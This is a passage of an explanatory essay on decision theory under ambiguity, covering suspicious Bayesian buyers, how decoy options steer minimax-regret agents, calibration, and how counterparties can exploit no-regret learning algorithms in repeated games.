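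### When the suspicion is wrong

A suspicious agent needs a roughly correct model of what the counterparty knows and wants. Suppose a buyer thinks that half of the people selling cars at $8,000 know their car's condition. It expects to gain $250 by buying, but if the true share is 90 per cent, it loses $350 on average. If it instead believed the share was 90 per cent when it was really half, it would refuse a purchase worth $250 on average. A buyer that gives zero probability to the seller being informed has a misspecified model, and no offer will make it suspicious.

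Sellers can also manipulate the buyer's model by offering an innocent explanation for a low price. Zeckhauser gives the examples of a house seller who claims to be moving closer to work, when the real reason is the morning traffic noise, and tourist shops that are always about to close down.

Suspicion can partly make up for other errors. In the example of the $29 warranty on spare parts, the agent wrongly thought that the failure rate was either 10 or 30 per cent, and after seeing 500 parts it was convinced the rate was 30 per cent. At that rate, the supplier would lose a dollar on every warranty. If the agent were sure that the supplier knew the rate and wouldn't sell at a loss, it would conclude that the rate was 10 per cent, value the warranty at $10 and correctly refuse.

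However, the parts had already put the odds at about 11,000 to 1 in favour of 30 per cent, so the agent would still buy the warranty unless it thought that fewer than about 1 in 600 suppliers would make such an offer at a loss.

Suspicion also fails if the counterparty's choice reveals nothing new. The judge with the wrong prior knew exactly what the prosecutor wanted, but his choice of investigation didn't depend on the true share of guilty defendants, so she couldn't learn from it that her prior was wrong.

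### Hostile opponents, indifferent ones and friends

A maxmin agent behaves as if it were playing against an opponent who sees its choice and then picks the worst prior in the set. It values bets on Ellsberg's urn the same way as a Bayesian agent with r = 1, which is certain that the organiser is hostile. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a theorem that extends the idea to ambiguity-averse agents in general, under mild conditions.

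The imagined game can even explain why the agent changes its mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite work by Emre Ozdenoren and James Peck, who showed that the sensible way to update depends on when the opponent moves. If an opponent could refill the urn after announcing that the ball is not yellow, an agent would have good reason to pay to prevent the announcement. In the bookmaker's examples, the agent paid for protection against an opponent who didn't exist, since nobody could touch the urn after the draw.

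The two agents value bets differently when the opponent isn't hostile. Suppose a friend fills the urn, making all sixty unknown balls black before offering a choice between red and black, or all yellow before offering the other pair. The table gives the chance of winning that each agent uses to value each bet. The Bayesian agent knows who filled the urn, and the maxmin agent keeps the widest set of priors throughout.

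| Who filled the urn | Bayesian: black | Bayesian: "red or yellow" | Maxmin: black | Maxmin: "red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Someone with no stake | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A friend | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

With an opponent, both agents choose the known odds and do equally well. If nobody has a stake, the maxmin agent loses nothing by taking red, but it would spend money to avoid black, and that money would be wasted. With a friend, it chooses a one-third chance of winning over a two-thirds chance, so it wins $33 less on average on a $100 bet.

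A maxmin agent could fix the problem by using a smaller set of priors when it deals with friends, but it would then need to judge who is a friend, as the suspicious Bayesian does.

Many investors avoid unfamiliar risks because somebody else might know more, even when this is very unlikely, and Zeckhauser thinks this leaves good deals for others. For example, Warren Buffett sold reinsurance to the California Earthquake Authority at a very favourable premium, and the buyer was extremely unlikely to have private information about earthquakes. Zeckhauser adds that an investor who uses maxmin will almost never invest.

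People can be too suspicious even of their own partners. Zeckhauser describes two partners with identical interests and initial beliefs who each receive private information about a quantity and announce their best estimates. After hearing each other's estimates, they announce revised ones, then revise again. If both reasoned correctly, their third estimates would be identical. According to Zeckhauser, real pairs do not come close to agreeing, because each partner gives too much weight to their own information.

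## How extra options on the menu steer a minimax-regret agent

A cautious agent can use the minimax-regret rule instead of the maxmin rule. Minimax regret is less pessimistic because it guards against missed gains as well as losses. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound.

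Suppose a free test of the ladder gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test leads to an average loss of 1.45. A maxmin agent that rules nothing out throws the ladder away whatever the test shows, because the loss from doing so is never more than 1. A minimax-regret agent follows the test, because following it limits regret to 0.45, whereas throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

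Regret depends on what else the agent could have chosen. A counterparty that writes the menu can therefore change the agent's choice by adding an option the agent never takes.

### A large machine that sells the medium one

Suppose a firm is buying a machine and doesn't know whether demand for its product will be low or high. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| Machine | Low demand | High demand | Largest regret if only A and B are on sale | Largest regret if C is too |
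|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small | 8 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| B: medium | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C: large | −5 | 9 | not on sale | 13 |

If the supplier offers only the small and medium machines, a minimax-regret agent buys the small one. Once the large machine is also on sale, an agent with the small one could miss out on 9 if demand is high, so the agent buys the medium one instead. It doesn't buy the large machine in either case.

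A Bayesian agent that assigns even odds values the machines at 4, 3.5 and 2, so it buys the small one from either menu. A maxmin agent that rules nothing out values them at 0, 2 and −5, so it always buys the medium one. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, adding or removing options never changes how the maxmin rule ranks the others.

Switching to the medium machine costs the firm $500 on average at even odds, and $6,000 if demand is sure to be low. The switch helps the firm if the chance of high demand is above 6/11. A smaller set of priors gives some protection. An agent that puts the chance of high demand between 40 and 60 per cent still switches, but one that puts it between 45 and 55 per cent buys the small machine from both menus.

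### What makes a good decoy

An added option affects regret only if it raises the best payoff available in some state. The large machine works as a decoy because it is the best when demand is high. An option that is worse than another in every state can't raise the best payoff, so a minimax-regret agent ignores it.

With the right decoy, a counterparty can get almost any choice it likes. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, state that if an option is the only best one in some state, adding a suitable decoy can make it the minimax-regret choice. The decoy should pay so much in that state that regret there outweighs regret everywhere else, and so little elsewhere that the agent doesn't choose the decoy itself. Bonanno's three acts, whose payoffs were (10, 10, 2), (1, 30, 1) and (4, 18, 7), show how this works:

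| Decoy's payoffs | Largest regret, act 1 | Largest regret, act 2 | Largest regret, act 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no decoy | 20 | 9 | 12 | act 2 |
| 40, −30, −30 | 30 | 39 | 36 | act 1 |
| −30, −30, 30 | 28 | 29 | 23 | act 3 |

People respond to a different kind of decoy. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 36 per cent of 106 people chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When another 115 people could also choose an unattractive pen, 46 per cent took the Cross pen and 2 per cent took the unattractive one. The unattractive pen was a worse version of the Cross pen, so minimax regret can't explain the increase.

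Gulko and Leung propose a rule that can, which they call maximin safety. An option's safety in a state is the gap between its payoff and the worst payoff on the menu:

safety(f, s) = u(f(s)) − min over g in M of u(g(s))

The agent chooses the option with the highest minimum safety. Suppose the supplier lists an obsolete medium machine that pays 1 if demand is low and 3 if it is high. The current medium machine pays more in both cases, so it is now never the worst option. The small machine is still the worst when demand is high.

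| Agent | Small and medium on sale | Large machine added | Obsolete machine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, even odds | small | small | small |
| Maxmin | medium | medium | medium |
| Minimax regret | small | medium | small |
| Maximin safety | indifferent | medium | medium |

A safety-seeking agent is easier to steer than a minimax-regret agent, because any seller can list a bad product, whereas steering a minimax-regret agent requires offering something that would be excellent in at least one state.

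### Charging for each switch

A supplier can also collect fees by changing the menu. Suppose the agent has the small machine. The supplier adds the large machine to the menu as a free swap and offers the medium one as a swap for $2,500. The agent's largest regret is 9 if it keeps the small machine and 8.5 if it pays for the medium one, so it pays.

The supplier then withdraws the large machine and offers the small one back for $400. The largest regret is now 5.6 for keeping the medium machine and 5.4 for swapping, so the agent pays again. It ends up with the machine it started with and $2,900 less. The supplier can repeat this because fees already paid reduce the payoff of every option equally and so don't affect regret.

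This requires a lot of control over what the agent can choose:

- The agent must have no other source of large machines. If a rival sells them on the same terms, the agent already counts their payoff, and it makes no difference whether this supplier lists them.
- The agent must believe that it could really have the large machine. An honest supplier has to be ready to deliver it, though this costs little if the agent never takes it.
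- The supplier must know the agent's payoffs fairly well. Here a decoy has to pay more than 6 if demand is high, or the agent keeps preferring the small machine. If it pays up to 11, it must also pay less than 2 if demand is low, or the agent may buy the decoy.
- The agent must consider only the current menu and not expect it to change.

A counterparty can even do without decoys if it offers swaps one at a time. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which minimax regret prefers each of three options to another in a circle. A simpler set of payoffs, in dollars, has the same effect:

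| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 10 |

An agent holding X could miss out on as much as $20 by refusing Z, but at most $10 by accepting it, so it would pay up to $5 to swap. It would pay the same to swap Z for Y, and then Y for X. If each swap costs $4, the agent ends up back with X and $12 poorer. If all three options are available at once, it keeps X.

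### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954. University of Washington's *Decisions Under Ignorance* states the condition that bears Chernoff's name. Let C(T) be the options an agent is willing to choose from a menu T, and let S be a smaller menu drawn from T. Then

if x is in S and x is in C(T), x must also be in C(S)

The minimax-regret agent violates this condition by choosing the medium machine from three but not from the first two.

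Savage, who introduced the regret rule, accepted that such choices are absurd if the rule is supposed to pick the best option. He compared them to telling a butcher that you will have duck instead of chicken because there are geese in the shop. But he defended minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. The rule looks more natural as a way for a group to compromise, with each state standing for one member's opinion. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after hearing that goose is available.

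Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this dependence on the menu as the sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. Gulko and Leung report that one of Stoye's conditions for minimax regret is that adding an option that is not strictly the best in any state leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Under this condition, adding the large machine can affect the choice, but adding the obsolete machine cannot.

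Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, defends the rule by questioning whether the violation does any harm. If the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option on the menu is at least as good in every state and better in some, so the agent hasn't made an obvious mistake. This defense works well for a doctor choosing between treatments, the kind of problem Manski studies. It doesn't cover a series of swaps, which can leave the agent worse off in every state even though each choice passes Manski's test.

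The effect of extra options is also hard to remove without giving up minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule depends continuously on regrets alone, and its ranking of two options never depends on a third, then it amounts to maximising expected payoff under some probabilities.

### Options that are no longer available

An agent could protect itself against withdrawn options by continuing to count them when it calculates regret. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish the menu of available options from the menu used to calculate regret. Their example is a student whose exam in two days may be hard or easy. The payoffs below are one set that fits their conditions.

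| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Play both days | 3 | 9 | 7 |

The student plays on the first day, planning to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two plans still open to her, her maximum regret is 4 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. If she also includes the plan of studying on both days in the comparison, her maximum regrets are 5 and 7, as before, so she studies.

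Halpern and Leung prove that a minimax-regret agent never reverses its plans if it learns nothing new about the world and keeps measuring regret against all its original options, including those it has lost. If it does learn something new, it must still count the lost options to rule out reversals in general, and its beliefs must also meet a condition similar to the rectangularity that prevents reversals by maxmin agents.

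There are also reasons to forget lost options. Consequentialism requires it, and an agent with a huge number of possible plans, such as someone choosing a career, may need to discard the bad ones to make any progress.

Remembering withdrawn options only partly protects an agent from the machine supplier. An agent that still counts the large machine after the supplier withdraws it won't pay $400 to get the small one back, which stops the cycle of fees. But it also keeps preferring the medium machine, so the supplier only has to offer the large one once. Halpern and Leung's result doesn't rule this out, because the large machine wasn't among the agent's original options.

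### When sellers write the menu

Anderson and Zachary are concerned about public planners who choose among projects proposed by different firms. Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret to help decide how much generating capacity to secure and which network projects to start. One of their examples has three projects whose benefits simply add up:

| Project | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
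|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, the planner builds both, and its largest regret is 1. Adding Z leads the planner to build only Y, because the best plan in the third scenario is then Y and Z together, which raises the regret from building X and Y to 3. A rival of the firm behind X could therefore get X rejected by proposing Z, without expecting to build anything.

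An ordinary seller can get a minimax-regret agent to buy an item it would otherwise refuse by also offering a larger quantity. Suppose an item is worth either $40 or $100 to the agent, and every item in the seller's stock is worth the same. At a price of $75, the agent could lose $35 by buying one or miss a $25 gain by refusing, so it refuses. If the seller also offers two for $150, the agent could miss a $50 gain by refusing. The largest possible regret from buying one is still $35, so the agent buys one.

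The amount it buys grows with the largest order on offer. If the price is x dollars and the agent can buy up to N items, it buys about

N · (100 − x)/60

of them. It buys four if the seller offers up to ten at $75, and loses $140 if they are worth $40 each. At $95, an offer of up to 100 items is enough to sell it eight. A Bayesian agent would pay $95 only if it thought there was at least a 92 per cent chance that the items were worth $100. The maxmin agent with a range from 0 to 2/3 would refuse every one of these offers.

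Some of the proposed defences work badly here. Checking that options are real would stop a seller from advertising stock it doesn't have, but this seller may be glad to sell all ten. Randomising doesn't remove the effect of a decoy either, as Savage showed. If the machine buyer can randomise, it buys the small machine with probability 6/11 when two machines are on sale, but only 2/11 when the large one is added. The buyer of $75 items would do worse by randomising, because it would buy a single item with probability 5/12 even without a decoy.

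Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median payoff in each state instead of the best one, which makes extreme decoys less effective. But this tends to favour options in the middle of the menu. The agent would still switch to the medium machine when the large one appeared, and would still buy one $75 item when the seller offered two.

A better defence is to fix the benchmark menu, the one used to calculate regret, before the seller makes any offers. The agent then ranks everything in a single order, so added options can't change its preference between two others, and nobody can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it began. If the benchmark menu is buying one item or none, the agent refuses the $75 items however many the seller offers. The firm would have to draw up this menu from its own needs and the wider market, because a supplier that wrote it could still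 decide which machine the agent buys.

Without such a benchmark, the weakness is serious for an agent that buys from sellers, because a seller can turn a refusal into a losing purchase just by listing a larger order. Even with one, minimax regret doesn't guarantee, as maxmin does, that the agent will do at least as well on average as it would by walking away. In the earlier example, an agent that rules nothing out would still buy the $55 item even if the seller offered only the items worth $40, because refusing has the larger possible regret.

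## Repeated play: predictable learners and randomising learners

An agent that deals with the same counterparty many times can learn from earlier rounds, but the counterparty can also learn to predict the agent. A supplier that knows which deliveries a firm's agent will inspect can put its faulty parts in the others. Whether the agent loses then depends less on how many priors it has than on whether it sometimes chooses at random.

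### A Bayesian that loses every round

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent thinks its opponent shows heads with some fixed probability in every round, and starts by treating all such probabilities as equally likely. If it has seen h heads in t rounds, Bayes' rule gives

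P(heads next) = (h + 1)/(t + 2)

The agent shows the likelier side, or heads if there is a tie. According to the survey article *Belief Learning*, this is a case of fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown described in 1951. An opponent who knows the rule can do the same sum and show the other side:

| Round | Agent's probability of heads | Agent shows | Opponent shows | Agent's result |
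|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 6 | 3/7 | tails | heads | −1 |

After 10,000 rounds the agent has lost 10,000. Showing heads every time against the same moves would have broken even, since the opponent showed each side 5,000 times. The agent's beliefs don't predict this loss. The probability it assigns to heads settles near 1/2, and the winnings it expected in each round add up to about 4.

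A different prior would not help. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that any deterministic algorithm with N actions loses every round on some sequence of outcomes, although some single action would have lost at most one round in N. To produce that sequence, the opponent only has to know the algorithm and the past play. The result also covers a maxmin agent that has to play and doesn't randomise. With the widest set of priors, such an agent values both sides at −1, so it might show heads every round and always lose.

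### Forecasts that an opponent can always spoil

Statisticians found the same weakness in weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain it will be calibrated. In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated for every sequence of weather.

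Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* gives a short proof. Suppose it snows exactly on the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50 per cent. Then it always snows when the forecaster thinks snow unlikely, and never otherwise. The opponent in matching pennies used the same rule, with heads in place of snow.

Belot also shows that the sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated are topologically rare. They can still be probable, and a Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences on which it would be miscalibrated. But Belot questions whether it can be rational to be certain of success at a task when most of the possibilities lead to failure.

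The remedy is to randomise. Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) describes a forecaster that draws each forecast at random and whose probability of being calibrated approaches 1, whatever its opponent does. Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021) explains such methods as balancing new errors against old ones. Suppose it has rained on six more of the "40 per cent" days than forecast, and on three fewer of the "50 per cent" days. The forecaster now says 40 per cent with probability 1/3 and 50 per cent with probability 2/3. Rain would make its record worse if it said 40 per cent and better if it said 50 per cent, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities the two effects almost cancel on average, so neither outcome harms the record much.

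Foster and Hart point out that this isn't really prediction, because the forecaster only manages its past record. If an opponent alternates between heads and tails, an agent that says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but misses the chance to win every round.

The opponent also must not see the random forecast before it moves. Foster and Hart show that a deterministic forecaster can pass a weaker test, which pools nearby forecasts such as 69.9 and 70 per cent, even if everyone sees its forecasts in advance. Passing this test is enough for an agent whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast. The agent in matching pennies switches abruptly from tails to heads at 50 per cent, so it would have to randomise near that point.

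One result here favours imprecise probabilities. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) let the forecaster give a narrow interval instead of a number and score the forecast by whichever end is closer to the outcome. The forecaster can then be calibrated against any opponent without randomising, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, compared with 1/√T for the best randomised forecaster. This scoring is generous, though, and an agent that forecasts a 49 to 51 per cent chance of heads still has to choose which side of the coin to show.

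### When Bayesian learning works

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study two Bayesian players who each best-respond to their beliefs about the other in an infinitely repeated game. If each initially gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, both eventually predict the play accurately. The players also end up in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

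In matching pennies, a short calculation shows how much a grain of truth is worth. Suppose the opponent follows a deterministic strategy to which the agent gave a prior probability of w. Whenever the agent loses, it had put a probability of at most 1/2 on the move the opponent actually made. The probabilities it gave to all the opponent's moves, multiplied together, can't come to less than w. So

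number of losses ≤ log₂(1/w)

If w is one in a million, the agent loses at most 19 rounds, however long the game lasts.

An opponent who predicts the agent's every move wins all 10,000 rounds, so the agent must have given the opponent's strategy a prior probability of no more than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Changing the prior doesn't help, because the opponent's strategy changes with it. For practical purposes, the agent's model is misspecified whatever prior it chooses.

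Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, note that a condition of this kind is quite weak in a game with a fixed number of rounds and much stronger in an endless one. In a finite game, it can guarantee almost nothing. For example, an agent that gives equal probability to every sequence of 10,000 moves has its grain of truth, but the formula allows it to lose 10,000 times.

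The condition is demanding even if neither player is trying to outguess the other. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2005) proves that for a large class of games, no beliefs can combine three properties that each seem reasonable. Loosely, the players learn to predict each other when both use strategies they had considered, they consider a rich enough range of strategies, and that range includes a best response to their own beliefs. For example, suppose each player thinks the other remembers only the last five rounds. The best response to that belief requires remembering more than five rounds, so each player uses a strategy that the other has ruled out.

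This doesn't prove that learning fails in practice. *Belief Learning* notes that fictitious play converges in many games even though the players have wrong beliefs about each other. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using sets of probability distributions. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution because it lets an agent have only a partial model of its opponent.

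### Multiplicative weights

An agent can protect itself without any model of its opponent. The best-known method is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, give it in this form:

1. Start every action with a score of 0.
2. In each round, choose action i with probability exp(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ), where Sᵢ is the action's score and η is a small positive number.
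3. See what the opponent did, and add to every action's score the payoff that it would have earned.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.0118 and the opponent has shown heads in 60 of the first 100 rounds. Heads then scores 20 and tails −20, so the agent shows heads with probability 62 per cent. If the opponent continues at the same rate, that probability reaches 99 per cent after 1,000 rounds. The agent adapts slowly to a pattern in its opponent's play and never becomes entirely predictable.

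The proof that this works follows the total weight W = Σᵢ exp(ηSᵢ), which starts at N, the number of actions. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the agent expects to earn rₜ in round t, given the opponent's move, a standard inequality shows that W grows by a factor of at most exp(ηrₜ + η²/2) in that round. After T rounds, W is still at least exp(ηS*), where S* is the score of the best single action. Taking logarithms gives

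S* − Σₜ rₜ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2

The left-hand side is the agent's expected regret. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln N / T), and the bound is then

regret ≤ √(2T ln N)

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 118, or 0.012 per round. Blum and Mansour use the same method of tracking the total weight to prove a looser bound for a close variant. Their bound is 333 here.

The bound applies even if the opponent knows the algorithm and works out the agent's probabilities before every round, as long as the opponent can't predict the random draw. The table compares three agents over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. The second agent tosses a fair coin every round, as a maxmin agent with the widest set of priors would if it could randomise.

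| Agent | Opponent that predicts the agent | Opponent that shows heads 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian using fictitious play | −10,000 | just under +4,000 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | −118 or better | +3,882 or better |

For the agents that randomise, these figures are averages. Chance could easily move the fair coin's total by 100 or 200 in either direction.

Multiplicative weights loses very little in either case, so it is a strong general-purpose method for this game. But its guarantee is only relative to the best single action. Blum and Mansour show that no algorithm can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best sequence of actions in hindsight. The version above also requires knowing the payoff that every action would have given. An agent that refuses a delivery may never learn what the parts were worth, in which case it needs a variant that learns only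 from the actions it takes.

### Steering a learner that has no regret

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent with low regret can't lose much. Most deals aren't zero-sum. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much a counterparty can earn from playing against someone it knows to be a no-regret learner. If the learner has no redundant actions, the counterparty can earn about its Stackelberg value by sticking to roughly the strategy it would have committed to. Against many common learners, it can earn much more.

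These are the mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is far below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights is an example. The table shows a game from Deng and colleagues, with the counterparty's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that in their version shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
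| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterparty would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the counterparty loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose it instead plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The learner's scores are:

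| After | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rounds | 500 | −5,000 | 0 |
| 5,500 rounds | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 rounds | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |

The learner mostly plays Left in the first half. After the switch, Left soon falls behind, but Middle did so badly in the first half that it doesn't catch up until the very end. So the learner plays Right for about 4,500 rounds, and the counterparty earns 2 in nearly all of them. Against multiplicative weights with the best η for three actions, the counterparty earns about 7,850 in total.

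The learner earns about −28, and no single action would have earned more than 0, so its regret is well within the bound of 148. It is also barely worse off than if the counterparty had played its Stackelberg strategy. However, it would have earned about 4,000 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. The regret in the bound above, which computer scientists call external regret, compares the agent with one fixed action. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the agent used:

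SwapReg(T) = max over π of Σₜ [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves in round t, and π is any rule that names a replacement for each action, such as "Middle instead of Right". Blum and Mansour compare it to telling an investor that every time they bought IBM, they should have bought Microsoft instead.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a counterparty can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. If the learner's swap regret is low, each action it played must have been close to a best response to the counterparty's mix of moves in the rounds where it played that action. The Stackelberg value is the most that the counterparty can earn from any mix when the learner plays a best response to it.

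Low external regret is enough if the learner has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In other games, an agent can get stronger protection from low swap regret. Blum and Mansour show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The resulting algorithm learns more slowly, since its regret bound grows in proportion to √(TN log N) instead of √(T log N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of actions.

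A counterparty may also find several learners harder to exploit than one. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners settle on an outcome that earns the counterparty 0, although its best Stackelberg value is 1.

### What the counterparty would have done instead

Both external and swap regret take the counterparty's moves as given. A third measure, policy regret, asks what the agent would have earned if it had behaved differently and the counterparty had reacted:

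PolicyReg(T) = max over a of Σₜ [u(a, bₜ(a)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

where bₜ(a) is the move that the counterparty would have made in round t if the agent had played a from the start.

Suppose a part is worth $60 to a firm, and a supplier charges $55 but would drop its price to $35 for good if the firm's agent ever refused. The agent chooses between two rules, "pay up to $60" and "pay up to $40". If it uses the first rule 1,000 times, it gains $5,000. At a constant price of $55, the second rule would have gained nothing, so the agent has no external regret and no swap regret. But with the second rule it would have refused once and then bought 999 parts at $35, gaining $24,975, so its policy regret is $19,975.

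A Bayesian buyer can get stuck in the same place. As *Belief Learning* explains, a grain of truth leads to accurate predictions only about what actually happens. A buyer that wrongly thinks the supplier would walk away after a refusal never refuses, so it never learns that the supplier would stay.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every counterparty. One supplier might give a permanent discount to buyers who refuse its first offer, and another to those who accept it. An agent that can't tell the suppliers apart may give the wrong response to the first offer, and nothing it does later will recover the discount.

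### Which learning algorithm to commit to

Low swap regret isn't the best choice against every counterparty. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a learner that announces its algorithm without knowing what the counterparty wants. They call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible counterparty and substantially better against some. Every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights is not.

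In their proof, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues represent each algorithm by a menu, the set of long-run combinations of moves that a counterparty could bring about against it. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu includes everything on that one and possibly more. A learner with no swap regret therefore gives the counterparty the least choice of any no-regret learner.

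A learner can sometimes do better by using an algorithm that the counterparty can manipulate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides gain from this. They also find infinitely many other Pareto-optimal algorithms, and suggest that a learner with a guess about the counterparty's aims could start from the smallest menu and add items that would help them both.

Brown and colleagues prove that when two players both use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one of them would do substantially better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. The result holds in almost every game where every equilibrium requires randomising. An agent that only defends itself may therefore give its counterparty the advantage of moving first.

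### What the counterparty has to know and compute

The counterparty in the three-action game knew the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows how important this knowledge is by constructing two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever strategy the counterparty uses without knowing which game it is in, some no-regret learner keeps it well below its Stackelberg value in one of them. Such a learner can make a few poor choices to hide its payoffs, as long as its average regret still shrinks.

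This protection is fragile, because a counterparty that knows how the learner updates may be able to infer the learner's payoffs from its moves. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this in two cases, one of which is a learner that has only two actions and improves its payoff at every step. A firm that uses a well-known algorithm with standard settings therefore cannot count on keeping its preferences secret. Low swap regret can even make the counterparty's task easier. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a learner with no swap regret.

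Even a counterparty that knows everything may be unable to compute the best plan efficiently. Assos and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights. In the hard cases, the algorithm's plan falls short of the best one by a fixed amount per round. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the best route through a set of cities, into a game against the learner.

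*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to all mean-based learners that react fast enough, and to counterparties that may randomise. Zero-sum games are much easier, because the counterparty can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round, and this comes within the learner's regret of the best possible plan.

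These results give a firm little reassurance. They concern finding the best plan in worst-case games that grow larger as play continues, and a counterparty may settle for a plan that is merely good. Playing Top and then Bottom, for example, took no difficult computation. Assos and colleagues also list several settings, including auctions and contracts, where researchers already have efficient methods of exploiting learners.

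### Whether a Bayesian ever needs to toss a coin

Randomising protects against the worst case, and a Bayesian that has settled beliefs about its opponent's next move never strictly needs it. If it shows heads with probability m, its expected utility is

m · EU(heads) + (1 − m) · EU(tails)

which can't be more than the larger of the two. An agent that thinks heads is 50.1 per cent likely strictly prefers to show heads, however easy that makes it to predict. A maxmin agent, by contrast, may strictly prefer the coin toss, because it values the hedge.

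A Bayesian can still have a reason to randomise if it suspects that its opponent's move depends on how it chooses. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its opponent can predict it, and that otherwise the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time. Always showing heads is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3 per round, while tossing a fair coin is worth 0, so the agent prefers to toss the coin.

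The agent has a reason to overrule the coin when it lands on tails. The opponent couldn't predict the toss, so by the agent's own calculation, heads is now worth +0.2 and tails −0.2. But if the agent overrules the coin whenever this happens, it always shows heads, and an opponent who can predict it will win every time. The agent has to commit to following the coin, much as the agent with the ambiguous contract did. Following the coin is easier for a maxmin agent with the widest set of priors, because both sides look equally bad to it after the toss and it has no reason to switch.

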